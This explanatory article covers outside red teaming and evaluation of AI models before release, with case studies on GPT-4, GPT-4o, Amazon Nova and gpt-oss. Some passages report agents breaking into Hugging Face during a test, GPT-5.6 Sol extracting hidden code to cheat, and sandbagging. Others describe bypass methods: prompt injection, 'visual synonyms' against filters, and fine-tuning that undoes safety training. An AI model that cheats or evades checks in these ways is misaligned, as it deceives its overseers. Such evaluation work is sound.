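# Outside expert feedback on AI systems before release

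## What outside feedback before release is and what it is meant to do

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often ask people outside the company to test, review or advise on a system before its public release. These outsiders include academics, doctors, security specialists, business customers, government institutes, nonprofit evaluation groups and members of communities that the system may affect. The aim is to catch bias and other harms while the developer (the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it) can still act on them. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people that puts some of them at a disadvantage.

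OpenAI has let outside groups evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In 2024 it was still unclear whether such testing would catch on more widely. By July 2026 it had largely become standard practice, according to *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Since then, a few evaluators have begun working inside AI companies.

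### How a developer makes a model, and where outsiders come in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. The developer first collects an immense number of examples from across the internet, then removes duplicates and harmful content and tries to improve the balance of topics and sources. Some bias starts at this stage. Most training data comes from Western sources, and models perform best in English.

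In pre-training, the developer runs this material through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Outsiders have usually been given access to a model well after this point.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Staff train it further on chosen examples, then apply reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, any of which may differ from the version released to the public. They may also make a helpful-only model, which answers every request, so that testers can measure what the model can do when it does not refuse.

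Outsiders can be involved at this stage, though their level of access varies considerably. OpenAI has given evaluators early checkpoints to test. Apollo Research wants outside groups to go further by comparing a series of checkpoints, inspecting the data and reward signals that shaped them, and reviewing the developer's record of what went wrong in training and how staff responded. It worries that a bad tendency may appear midway through training and then become hidden, so that the final checkpoint shows no sign of it. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain how often this would happen.

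GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT, the product, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. The filters are one kind of safeguard, along with training and monitoring that aim to stop the system from giving harmful help or behaving badly. Testing the model without safeguards shows what it can do, while testing the complete system shows what a user could get out of it. OpenAI let groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety test GPT-5 both ways.

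Developers can also use a model inside the company, often long before its public release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know particularly little about this stage because they don't use these systems and have little information about them.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes a typical process in two steps. Staff check whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside findings can inform both steps, but testers need the final checkpoint or something close to it, so any time they take delays the launch. At launch the developer usually publishes a system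 card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The last stage, monitoring and updating, continues for as long as people use the system.

### What the terms cover

A system is released once people other than the developer and its chosen testers can use it. Release therefore includes a trial that anyone can join, but not one limited to a few hand-picked customers.

An outsider is someone who does not work for the developer and whose conclusions the developer does not dictate. The second condition excludes the contract workers many developers pay to compare a model's answers, because those workers apply the developer's own guidelines. Developers use their ratings as rewards to train the model, a technique confusingly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and do not ask them whether the system is fit to release.

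"Outside" is also a weaker word than "independent." An independent outsider has no stake in the answer as well.

Feedback is any finding, judgement or advice about a system that reaches the developer in time to affect what it releases. OpenAI sorts much of its work with outsiders into three forms. In an independent evaluation, an outside group applies its own methods and reaches its own conclusion. In a methodology review, the group examines the developer's tests and reasoning instead of running new tests. In specialist probing, experts try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and rate its answers in a structured survey. Two other common forms are red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, and stakeholder consultation, which means asking people who will use or be affected by a system how it should behave.

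The Frontier Model Forum classifies outside work by its purpose. Outsiders can confirm that the developer's tests were sound, try different methods to see whether the conclusions hold up, or supply expertise and staff time that the developer lacks. The Forum believes outside work complements internal safety work but cannot replace it.

Feedback differs from an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as a third party's rigorous verification of the company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. An audit needs claims or standards to check against, and it produces a conclusion that insurers, customers or governments can rely on. Feedback can be useful without either, as when a biologist tells a developer that the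 model's laboratory advice was alarmingly specific. The boundary is not sharp, since a methodology review also verifies a developer's claims and can look much like a small audit.

Unlike a regulator, an outside tester can advise against a release but cannot forbid it. A developer that receives a damning report can still launch unless a law or contract prevents it.

Users also give feedback after launch, but by then some of the harm has already happened. The advantage of their reports is that they come from more people, and a wider variety of people, than any earlier test can involve. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the most dangerous ways of attacking a system may be discovered only after launch, when many different adversaries start trying.

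### Four hard cases

A paid contractor can still be an outsider. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and makes no payment conditional on the results. Excluding everyone who took money would rule out much of the field. Contractors count as outsiders if they decide the method and the conclusion, for example by designing the test and writing up the result. A contractor who runs the developer's own test script during a busy week is extra labour.

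An outsider who is paid may not be independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to take no reward that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with the companies. A contractor could easily meet the first condition and fail the second. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

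Suppose a cloud computing firm owns shares in a developer, plans to sell access to the developer's next model, and has its own security staff attack that model first. Their findings count as outside feedback because they don't work for the developer and they choose their own attacks. They may even try harder than most, because their employer's customers will suffer from anything they miss. But their employer also profits if the launch goes well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and specifies that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, so by that measure the investor's red team is not independent.

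In November 2026 OpenAI named four groups that would work within the company as embedded evaluators, outsiders with some of an employee's access. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff are to spend six weeks on site from early December, using OpenAI's devices and computing power but taking no pay from the company. OpenAI approves each person and decides on any request for further access. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. These evaluators are still outsiders even when they work on site, because they answer to another employer and write their own conclusions. It would be hard to call them outsiders if OpenAI could rewrite their findings.

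A model that staff have used for months still counts as unreleased under the definition above, so outside work on it is feedback before release. For example, in February and March 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

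Outside feedback before release can still come too late, because AI systems can now cause harm while they are being developed and tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that AI agents, which carry out many steps in the real world with little supervision, blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment.

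### The argument for outside feedback

Developers and evaluators give many reasons for bringing in outsiders. Put together, they form an argument with five premises:

1. Outsiders notice things that the developer's staff miss.
2. They get enough access and time to find them.
3. Together they cover the people and uses that matter.
4. They are independent and can report what they find.
5. The developer acts on what they report.

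Outside input is therefore a check on bias and harm. "Check" here has to mean that fewer harms reach the public than would have without outside input, not just that someone inspected the system.

Outside feedback prevents a harm only if all five premises hold for that harm, so it may prevent only a minority of harms even if each premise usually holds. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise held for 80% of the harms in a new system, and that the failures were unrelated. Outside feedback would then prevent only about a third of those harms (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even strong evidence for one premise therefore cannot establish the conclusion. A premise may also hold for one kind of harm and fail for another.

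Two arguments support the claim that outsiders notice what staff miss. The first, which OpenAI gives as its reason for seeking outside assessments, is that people who build a system have blind spots and tend to confirm their own beliefs about it. Second, Apollo Research argues that a developer has no commercial reason to look for a model's bad intentions if they are hard to observe in the finished product, and that the developer's safety teams are short of time anyway. However, staff know their own system far better than outsiders do. If outsiders find only what the developer already knew, their work might still give the public a reason to believe the developer's claims, but it would not prevent any additional harm.

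Whether a capable outsider can find anything depends on access and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access ranges from asking the model questions to examining its internal workings and retraining it. Time can be very short. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Too little of any of these can lead to a false negative, where a test misses a danger that is there. This could leave the public worse off than no test at all if the developer takes the clean result as a reason to release the model.

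Coverage depends on all the testers taken together. Even if every test is rigorous, a group of people that no tester thought about, or a use that no tester tried, will go unexamined. Broad coverage matters more for finding bias than for finding most other harms, because bias is a difference between groups, and a tester who looks at only one group cannot see it. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. A panel of only Americans could have tested those models carefully and found little wrong.

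The fourth premise requires testers to be both independent and free to speak publicly, and either condition can fail without the other. Testers who depend on the developer may soften their conclusions or avoid the questions most likely to embarrass it, which leaves even the developer poorly informed. If testers are independent but bound to silence, they may tell the developer everything and it may fix every problem, but nobody else can know whether it did. Confidentiality agreements are normal in this work, and before OpenAI's assessors publish, the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

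Finally, the developer has to act on the feedback. It might retrain the model, add a safeguard, or narrow or delay the release. For example, outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI changed the method, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. If developers do not respond to a warning, the harm will still reach the public, even if the other four premises are true.

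## Red teaming and probing by recruited specialists

OpenAI first recruited outside red teamers for DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company has run its campaigns since then. The developer sets the scope of a campaign and decides what to do with the results, unlike in an independent evaluation. Finding unknown problems is a main purpose of red teaming, so its record is a good test of the first premise, that outsiders notice things the developer's staff miss.

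### How a campaign works

Staff choose the risk areas first, because they have seen the early test results and expect certain abilities to have improved. They also consider which rules people broke with earlier systems and how people are likely to use the new one. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who or what would cause it. For bias, one question is whether the model would treat people differently by race, religion or politics if someone used it to decide on hiring, education or credit. Testers can then narrow or widen the list of areas.

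Developers choose recruits according to the risks they want to examine. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, it was more concerned with misleading images and biased depictions of people. Recruits can be academic groups, companies that sell red teaming, or individuals with relevant expertise or a talent for breaking systems.

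Next, staff decide which version the testers will get. Testing an early checkpoint without safeguards leaves the developer time to respond to the findings, but the model is awkward to use, and later training may make the findings obsolete. Outside experts found GPT-4's base model so difficult to use that OpenAI concentrated on instruction-following versions, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A version with some safeguards lets testers try to get past the model's refusals, and one with nearly all of them is close to what the public will use. Only the released product is exactly what the public will use, but testing at that stage happens after users already have access.

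Testing the wrong version of a model can make the results hard to interpret. METR saw no signs of sabotage or deception when it reviewed logs from a red teaming simulation with Amazon's Nova Premier model, but Amazon's filters had been running during the trials. METR therefore recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off, to rule out that the model had seemed weaker than it was, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025).

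Testers then receive instructions and access to the model. Developers give open-ended instructions to discover new risks, but when checking a known risk they specify what kind of attacker to imitate and what format to report in. API access lets testers send thousands of prompts automatically, while the finished product shows them what an ordinary user would experience. OpenAI has also used a platform that displays several answers side by side.

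Testers record their findings, usually in a set format. They save the prompt and the answer, or the whole conversation, and note the type of risk, how serious it is and why they think so. Without a chemist's explanation of why an answer is dangerous, staff with no chemistry training may be unable to judge it.

After the campaign, staff sort the findings by whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave. The company makes the final decision at this step, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers may disagree with it about what is acceptable.

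A finding can then become training data, a new safeguard, a usage rule or a repeatable test. With DALL-E 2, testers got past the filters against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before launch. With DALL-E 3, testers exposed several weak spots, including misleading images and pictures of self-harm. Staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' prompts. They then used GPT-4 to check that the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 either refused each forbidden request or rewrote it acceptably. Usage rules matter most for misuse that nobody could recognise from a single answer and that the developer has to catch by monitoring accounts.

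A human red-teaming campaign covers only a few versions of a system, but a test built from its findings can be rerun with little effort on every later version. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker can hide instructions for it in a web page, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI built a test for this from scenarios that red teamers had identified. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the new agent ignored the planted instructions 95% of the time, compared with 82% and 89% for two versions of Operator, an earlier browsing agent. In a related test, the attack tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out. The new agent resisted 67% of the time, down from 75% for the better version of Operator. These figures describe the model alone, without the filters and user confirmations around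 it, but they show how tests built from old attacks can reveal that a new system is worse in some respect, though such tests are much less likely to reveal a new kind of attack.

Red teaming campaigns take a lot of money and staff time, which smaller developers may not have. Testers can suffer psychological harm from spending their days with violent or hateful material. A newly discovered attack can leak and help the people the testing was meant to stop. Ahmad and colleagues also worry that early access gives testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

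### The GPT-4 and GPT-4o campaigns

OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and released it in March 2023. More than 50 people took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, fairness, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI says its choice of testers introduced biases, since most had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

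One expert asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home from simple ingredients and kitchen supplies. An early version of the model gave the steps. OpenAI collected more data to train the model to refuse such requests, and the launch version refused the same prompt.

The testing also produced evidence of bias, including demeaning associations with marginalised groups. The result was less satisfactory here, as *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the launch version still reinforced social biases. Training a model to refuse requests can stop it from giving a dangerous recipe, but is less useful against stereotypes because they may appear in answers to innocent questions, which the model has no reason to refuse.

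OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a larger campaign for GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak. More than 100 testers worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. They had backgrounds in 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages.

| Phase | Testers | Version | Type of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints still in development | Single exchanges, in speech and text |
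| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Single and longer exchanges, with images as input |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards | Longer exchanges, with images as input and output |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Live spoken conversation, with video as input |

Most of the testers joined late. Only ten people worked on the early checkpoints, when a fundamental change would have been easiest to make. On the other hand, some problems only appear in live conversation through the real app, which testers could not use until the fourth phase.

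### From a tester's note to a changed system

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice in its answers without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues credit red teamers with discovering this.

The finding was hard to classify. OpenAI already knew that voice imitation could help fraudsters impersonate people, but in this case the model had drifted from the voice it was supposed to use, with no fraudster involved. Staff covered both problems with a rule that the model should speak only in one of a few preset voices, which OpenAI had made with voice actors.

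They enforced the rule in two ways. In training, they used recordings in the preset voices as examples of ideal answers. They also built a classifier, a program that checks the model's speech as it is generated and cuts it off if the voice does not match. To test the classifier, they collected clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and samples of other synthetic and human voices.

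The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests, and the company concluded that the remaining risk was minimal. The model still had the weakness, so the protection depended on the classifier. The classifier also raised some false alarms, and OpenAI warned that it might cut off conversations in languages other than English more often than necessary. Nobody would have learned this without testing the classifier separately by language.

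The variety of voices and accents in the testers' recordings also helped OpenAI create bias tests, which checked whether GPT-4o performs equally well for different speakers. In one comparison, the model did marginally but not significantly worse with a diverse set of 27 human voices than with OpenAI's own synthetic ones. All 27 samples were in English, so the result is little evidence of how well the model performs for speakers of the other 44 languages in the campaign.

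### How specialist probing differs

Red teamers attack a system's safeguards, whereas specialist probing can take place with the safeguards removed.

For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited panels of biology experts to work with a helpful-only model. Each expert made up a realistic scenario and worked through it from start to finish with the model's help. They then rated how useful the model's guidance would be to an expert like themselves and to a novice. They also noted where the model had given material help with a step and where it had only produced a summary.

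The two ratings matter for different reasons. The model might only save time for an expert, who could probably do the work anyway, but a novice might be unable to start without it. OpenAI activates extra safeguards when a model reaches "High" biological capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent met this threshold, but treated it as "High" as a precaution. The panel's ratings were one part of the assessment.

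VentureBeat reported that 16 testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs tried to extract dangerous biological information from the same product, and that before launch OpenAI fixed 16 critical vulnerabilities that red teamers had found. Red teaming and probing can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and both can be correct, because a model might be very dangerous without safeguards but hard to misuse with them.

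The weakness of probing is that experts have to guess what a novice would find helpful. Someone who has performed a procedure a hundred times may have forgotten which step beginners get wrong. An uplift study avoids this guesswork by giving novices a task and comparing those who have a model with those who do not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. Participants did the tasks on a computer, though, so the study did not test the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

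### Contracted firms: Amazon's Nova models

Amazon's account of its Nova models describes campaigns by organisations rather than individual recruits. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), a technical report, describes the work of four of them:

- ActiveFence, a content moderation company with more than 150 specialists, wrote over 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. Its work covered hate speech, extremism and political misinformation, among other areas.
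- Deloitte asked the model 30 questions about biology. Its team judged the answers for scientific accuracy and for usefulness to someone who wanted to cause harm, then dug deeper wherever an answer looked worrying.
- The Gomes Group, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, ran automated tests with 39 hazardous chemicals and 362 common ones. It also checked by hand whether someone could assemble a dangerous plan out of separate, harmless-looking requests.
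- Nemesys Insights, which studies national security risks, split eight experts into two teams and gave them six hours to plan how a group might acquire and use or transport radioactive or nuclear material.

When testing exposed a risk, Amazon staff collected similar examples and added them to later rounds of training. But the technical report mostly gives the size of the effort, such as the number of prompts, rather than what the testers found. For this reason, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study that scored companies against their pledges to the US government, gave Amazon no credit for reporting on adversarial testing.

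Amazon chose these partners partly because they had done red teaming for other developers. That experience is useful, but if several developers hire the same few firms, whatever those firms overlook could reach the public in several products at once.

Amazon disclosed more about a later model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study by Nemesys, with nearly 800 participants. The study concluded that the model was below Amazon's danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That threshold is high, since the model would have to enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. But the study also found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for a radiological attack. In response, Amazon strengthened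 its filters and its monitoring for relevant topics.

This is a clear case of outside work leading to a change, even though the model had passed. The case would be more convincing if Amazon had given the size of the improvement or repeated the study with the new filters. Krishna and colleagues also take the results for the other three kinds of weapon as confirmation that the existing safeguards work. That doesn't follow unless the model would have been dangerous without them, and it might have lacked the information needed to help.

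### Do outsiders notice what staff miss?

Outside testers made real discoveries in these campaigns, but staff might have made the same ones. Developers could check by having staff and outsiders test the same version separately and then comparing their findings, but none of the developers above reports doing this. Amazon's own testers, for example, had developed more than 300 attack techniques, and Amazon does not report how many of ActiveFence's 9,700 prompts revealed anything new.

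The case for recruiting outside specialists is strongest where staff lack the knowledge to recognise a problem. A developer might employ hundreds of engineers but nobody who knows how a group would move nuclear material, so its staff could read a dangerous answer on the subject and see nothing wrong with it. The case is weaker for tasks that need only general ingenuity, such as finding wording that gets past a filter, because staff can practise these all year.

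There is some evidence that closeness to a system narrows people's thinking. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Some tested their own employer's systems, while others worked for outsourcing firms, universities or government projects. One university researcher said that internal testers know how their colleagues trained the model, so they look for faults there and become less creative. Ren and colleagues call this organisational inertia.

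But being an outsider did not always help. One outside expert, invited to test a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. Testing from such a list can only find problems that its compilers had already thought of. An employee of an outsourcing firm recalled that, by the fifth day of testing, his boss was hinting that they should let the defenders win. Another outsourced tester's team found a way to pause the sensors that fed a weather prediction system. Leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks.

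Ren and colleagues call a second pattern resistance and trace it largely to timing. Eleven interviewees said red teaming started only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework. In a third pattern, which the researchers call "mediocracy", a company fixes only the worst problems to satisfy regulators. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender.

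The interviews show how these pressures work but not how common they are. The sample was small, more than half the participants had under a year of experience, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. The study also covers different organisations from the OpenAI and Amazon campaigns. Still, it suggests that the premise is likely to fail when the developer sets the list of things to look for, or when testers know that a serious finding would be unwelcome.

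Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that armies and intelligence agencies developed red teaming to challenge the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in a finished model. They say companies therefore neglect how the model interacts with other software, real users and the institutions that depend on it. The paper is a conceptual critique based on the history of red teaming and existing research rather than new data.

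The paper proposes involving red teams at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. Later, it would examine whether the training data leaves out some groups of people, and whether performance gets worse after launch. The paper also makes six recommendations, including shared channels for reporting flaws that affect several companies' models, and continued monitoring for changes in behaviour.

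If Majumdar and colleagues are right, outsiders recruited after training may find many faults in a model but miss the most important mistake, which was building it for its intended purpose. Their proposal would be demanding, though, because a developer might have to show outsiders its plans years before launch, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to examine them all in advance. They also acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI, because AI models behave less predictably than ordinary software.

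Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made the best-known criticism of red teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which reviewed recent industry cases and the research literature. They found no settled view of what red teaming means or what role it could play in regulation. They accepted that companies might be using it effectively in private, but concluded that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them. They also offered a bank of questions to guide future exercises. Developers have since published more about their methods, as the OpenAI and Amazon accounts show, but they still publish far less about what testers found and which problems the developers left unfixed.

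Microsoft staff reply to sceptics of red teaming in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They concede that there are many open questions about how to conduct red teaming and whether it works, but offer case studies and eight lessons from their experience with more than 100 of the company's products. They describe red teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems rather than testing models in isolation, which partly answers the complaint that the practice is too narrow. Because the company was testing its own products, the paper is better evidence that red teaming finds problems than that outsiders find problems staff would have missed.

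In OpenAI's more modest reply, Ahmad and colleagues agree that red teaming cannot serve as a complete assessment of risk. They say it must be paired with thresholds set by people outside the company and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it reveals. They defend it as a way to explore a new kind of system before anyone knows enough to design a proper test. The voice imitation in GPT-4o is a good example, because someone would have had to imagine the problem before writing a standard test for it.

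They also expect the work to become harder. As models improve, testers need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous and more effort to break the safeguards. Automated attacks can do some of the routine work. Amazon already uses a language model to generate new hostile prompts from ones that people wrote, and keeps the successful ones for the next round. That leaves human specialists to judge the most difficult answers, which fewer people will be qualified to do.

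## Tests and reviews by independent evaluation groups

Some organisations test AI systems as their main work, and developers bring them in for their methods as well as their knowledge. METR measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio tests for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and Irregular tests hacking ability. These groups know what access they need and why, so their experience is a good test of the second premise, that outsiders get enough access and time to find problems. The evaluations below concern severe risks like these rather than bias.

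An independent evaluation makes sense when an outside group has its own test and can run it with the access the developer offers. The developer then gets a second measurement that is unlikely to share the mistakes in its own. A methodology review makes more sense when the work is too expensive to repeat, or needs computing power and skills that few organisations outside the large developers have. Reviewers can find flaws in the developer's reasoning, but they have to trust that its data are complete.

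### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, testers can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets testers examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values it computes while producing an answer), and retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

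Ordinary queries can reveal harmful behavior but cannot rule it out, because nobody can try every possible input. Casper and colleagues point out that the results can also mislead, since a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query-only, or black-box, access as the minimum that any auditor should have. Such access works on any kind of model and yields evidence about how the actual system behaves in practice, though that evidence is weaker now that models can often tell when someone is testing them.

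A version without safeguards shows what a model could do if it did not refuse. Access to the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, helps show whether a model that failed was really trying. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. But written reasoning is imperfect evidence. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

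Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, lets testers check whether an attacker could restore abilities that safety training had suppressed. Several studies found that a small number of harmful examples could undo a model's safety training almost entirely. This matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or sell fine-tuning as a service, or if someone might steal the model.

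Testers with access to a model's weights and activations can look for what it represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users' politics. Queries alone only let a tester compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but access to activations lets the tester train a separate program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the program can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to users' politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect. White-box access also allows more powerful attacks, including strings of apparent nonsense that get past a model's safeguards and that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of.

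Even with access to a model's weights, outside evaluators need documents and data to judge whether the developer's own tests were sound or where a bias came from. For instance, an evaluator who knows that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training examples can look for the biases that group is likely to have passed on.

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels. They suggest black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information for a model significantly more capable than the last. White-box access with comprehensive information might suit a dramatic advance, or a case where the release decision depends on the result. They find that in practice evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Without the developer's cooperation, evaluators have to wait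 for the release. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models from China this way.

The main objection to deeper access is that secrets could leak. The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer can let outsiders run their analyses without copying the weights, or host them on site, as nuclear facilities host international inspectors. They add that employees, whom competitors regularly recruit, may be a greater risk than auditors.

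### A methodology review: gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI had to consider how an attacker could modify the model. Its staff simulated such an attack by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then checked whether it reached the company's "High" danger threshold. Few outsiders could have repeated this work, so OpenAI asked METR and others to review it.

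OpenAI limited the review to recommendations about drawing out the model's dangerous abilities or adding tests. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. According to METR (2025), the reviewers received a draft paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on an older model, o4-mini. They could also question the researchers.

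METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It was particularly concerned about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's three other biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so an error in this test could change the verdict on a model.

METR asked OpenAI to check the test's robustness. An earlier version had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to its fine-tuning data, so that its simulated attacker had trained the model on the skill the test measured. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that staff added a similar test with questions that the model could not have seen in training.

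According to the model card, reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers considered highly urgent. METR made 17 recommendations and understood OpenAI to have adopted nine, but the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. OpenAI also explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from OpenAI's danger thresholds because the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same signal.

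METR considers one of its urgent recommendations only partly addressed. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it has internal thresholds, set in advance, for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR could help OpenAI measure the model's abilities more accurately, but without the thresholds it could not check what level of ability would have led OpenAI to classify the model as "High".

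OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below "High" even after the hostile fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the paper under review, found that the fine-tuned versions were less capable overall than o3. SecureBio independently evaluated a fine-tuned version and also placed it below o3, but generally above DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open model available for comparison. OpenAI argued from its own follow-up tests that newer open models had since caught up. SecureBio independently confirmed how the model compared with o3, but the claim that its release would add little to the danger from existing open models relied partly on OpenAI's tests.

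### An evaluation without a clear result: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with unusually good access. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's raw reasoning, advice on how to get its best performance, and answers to a questionnaire on risk (METR, 2026).

METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

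| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
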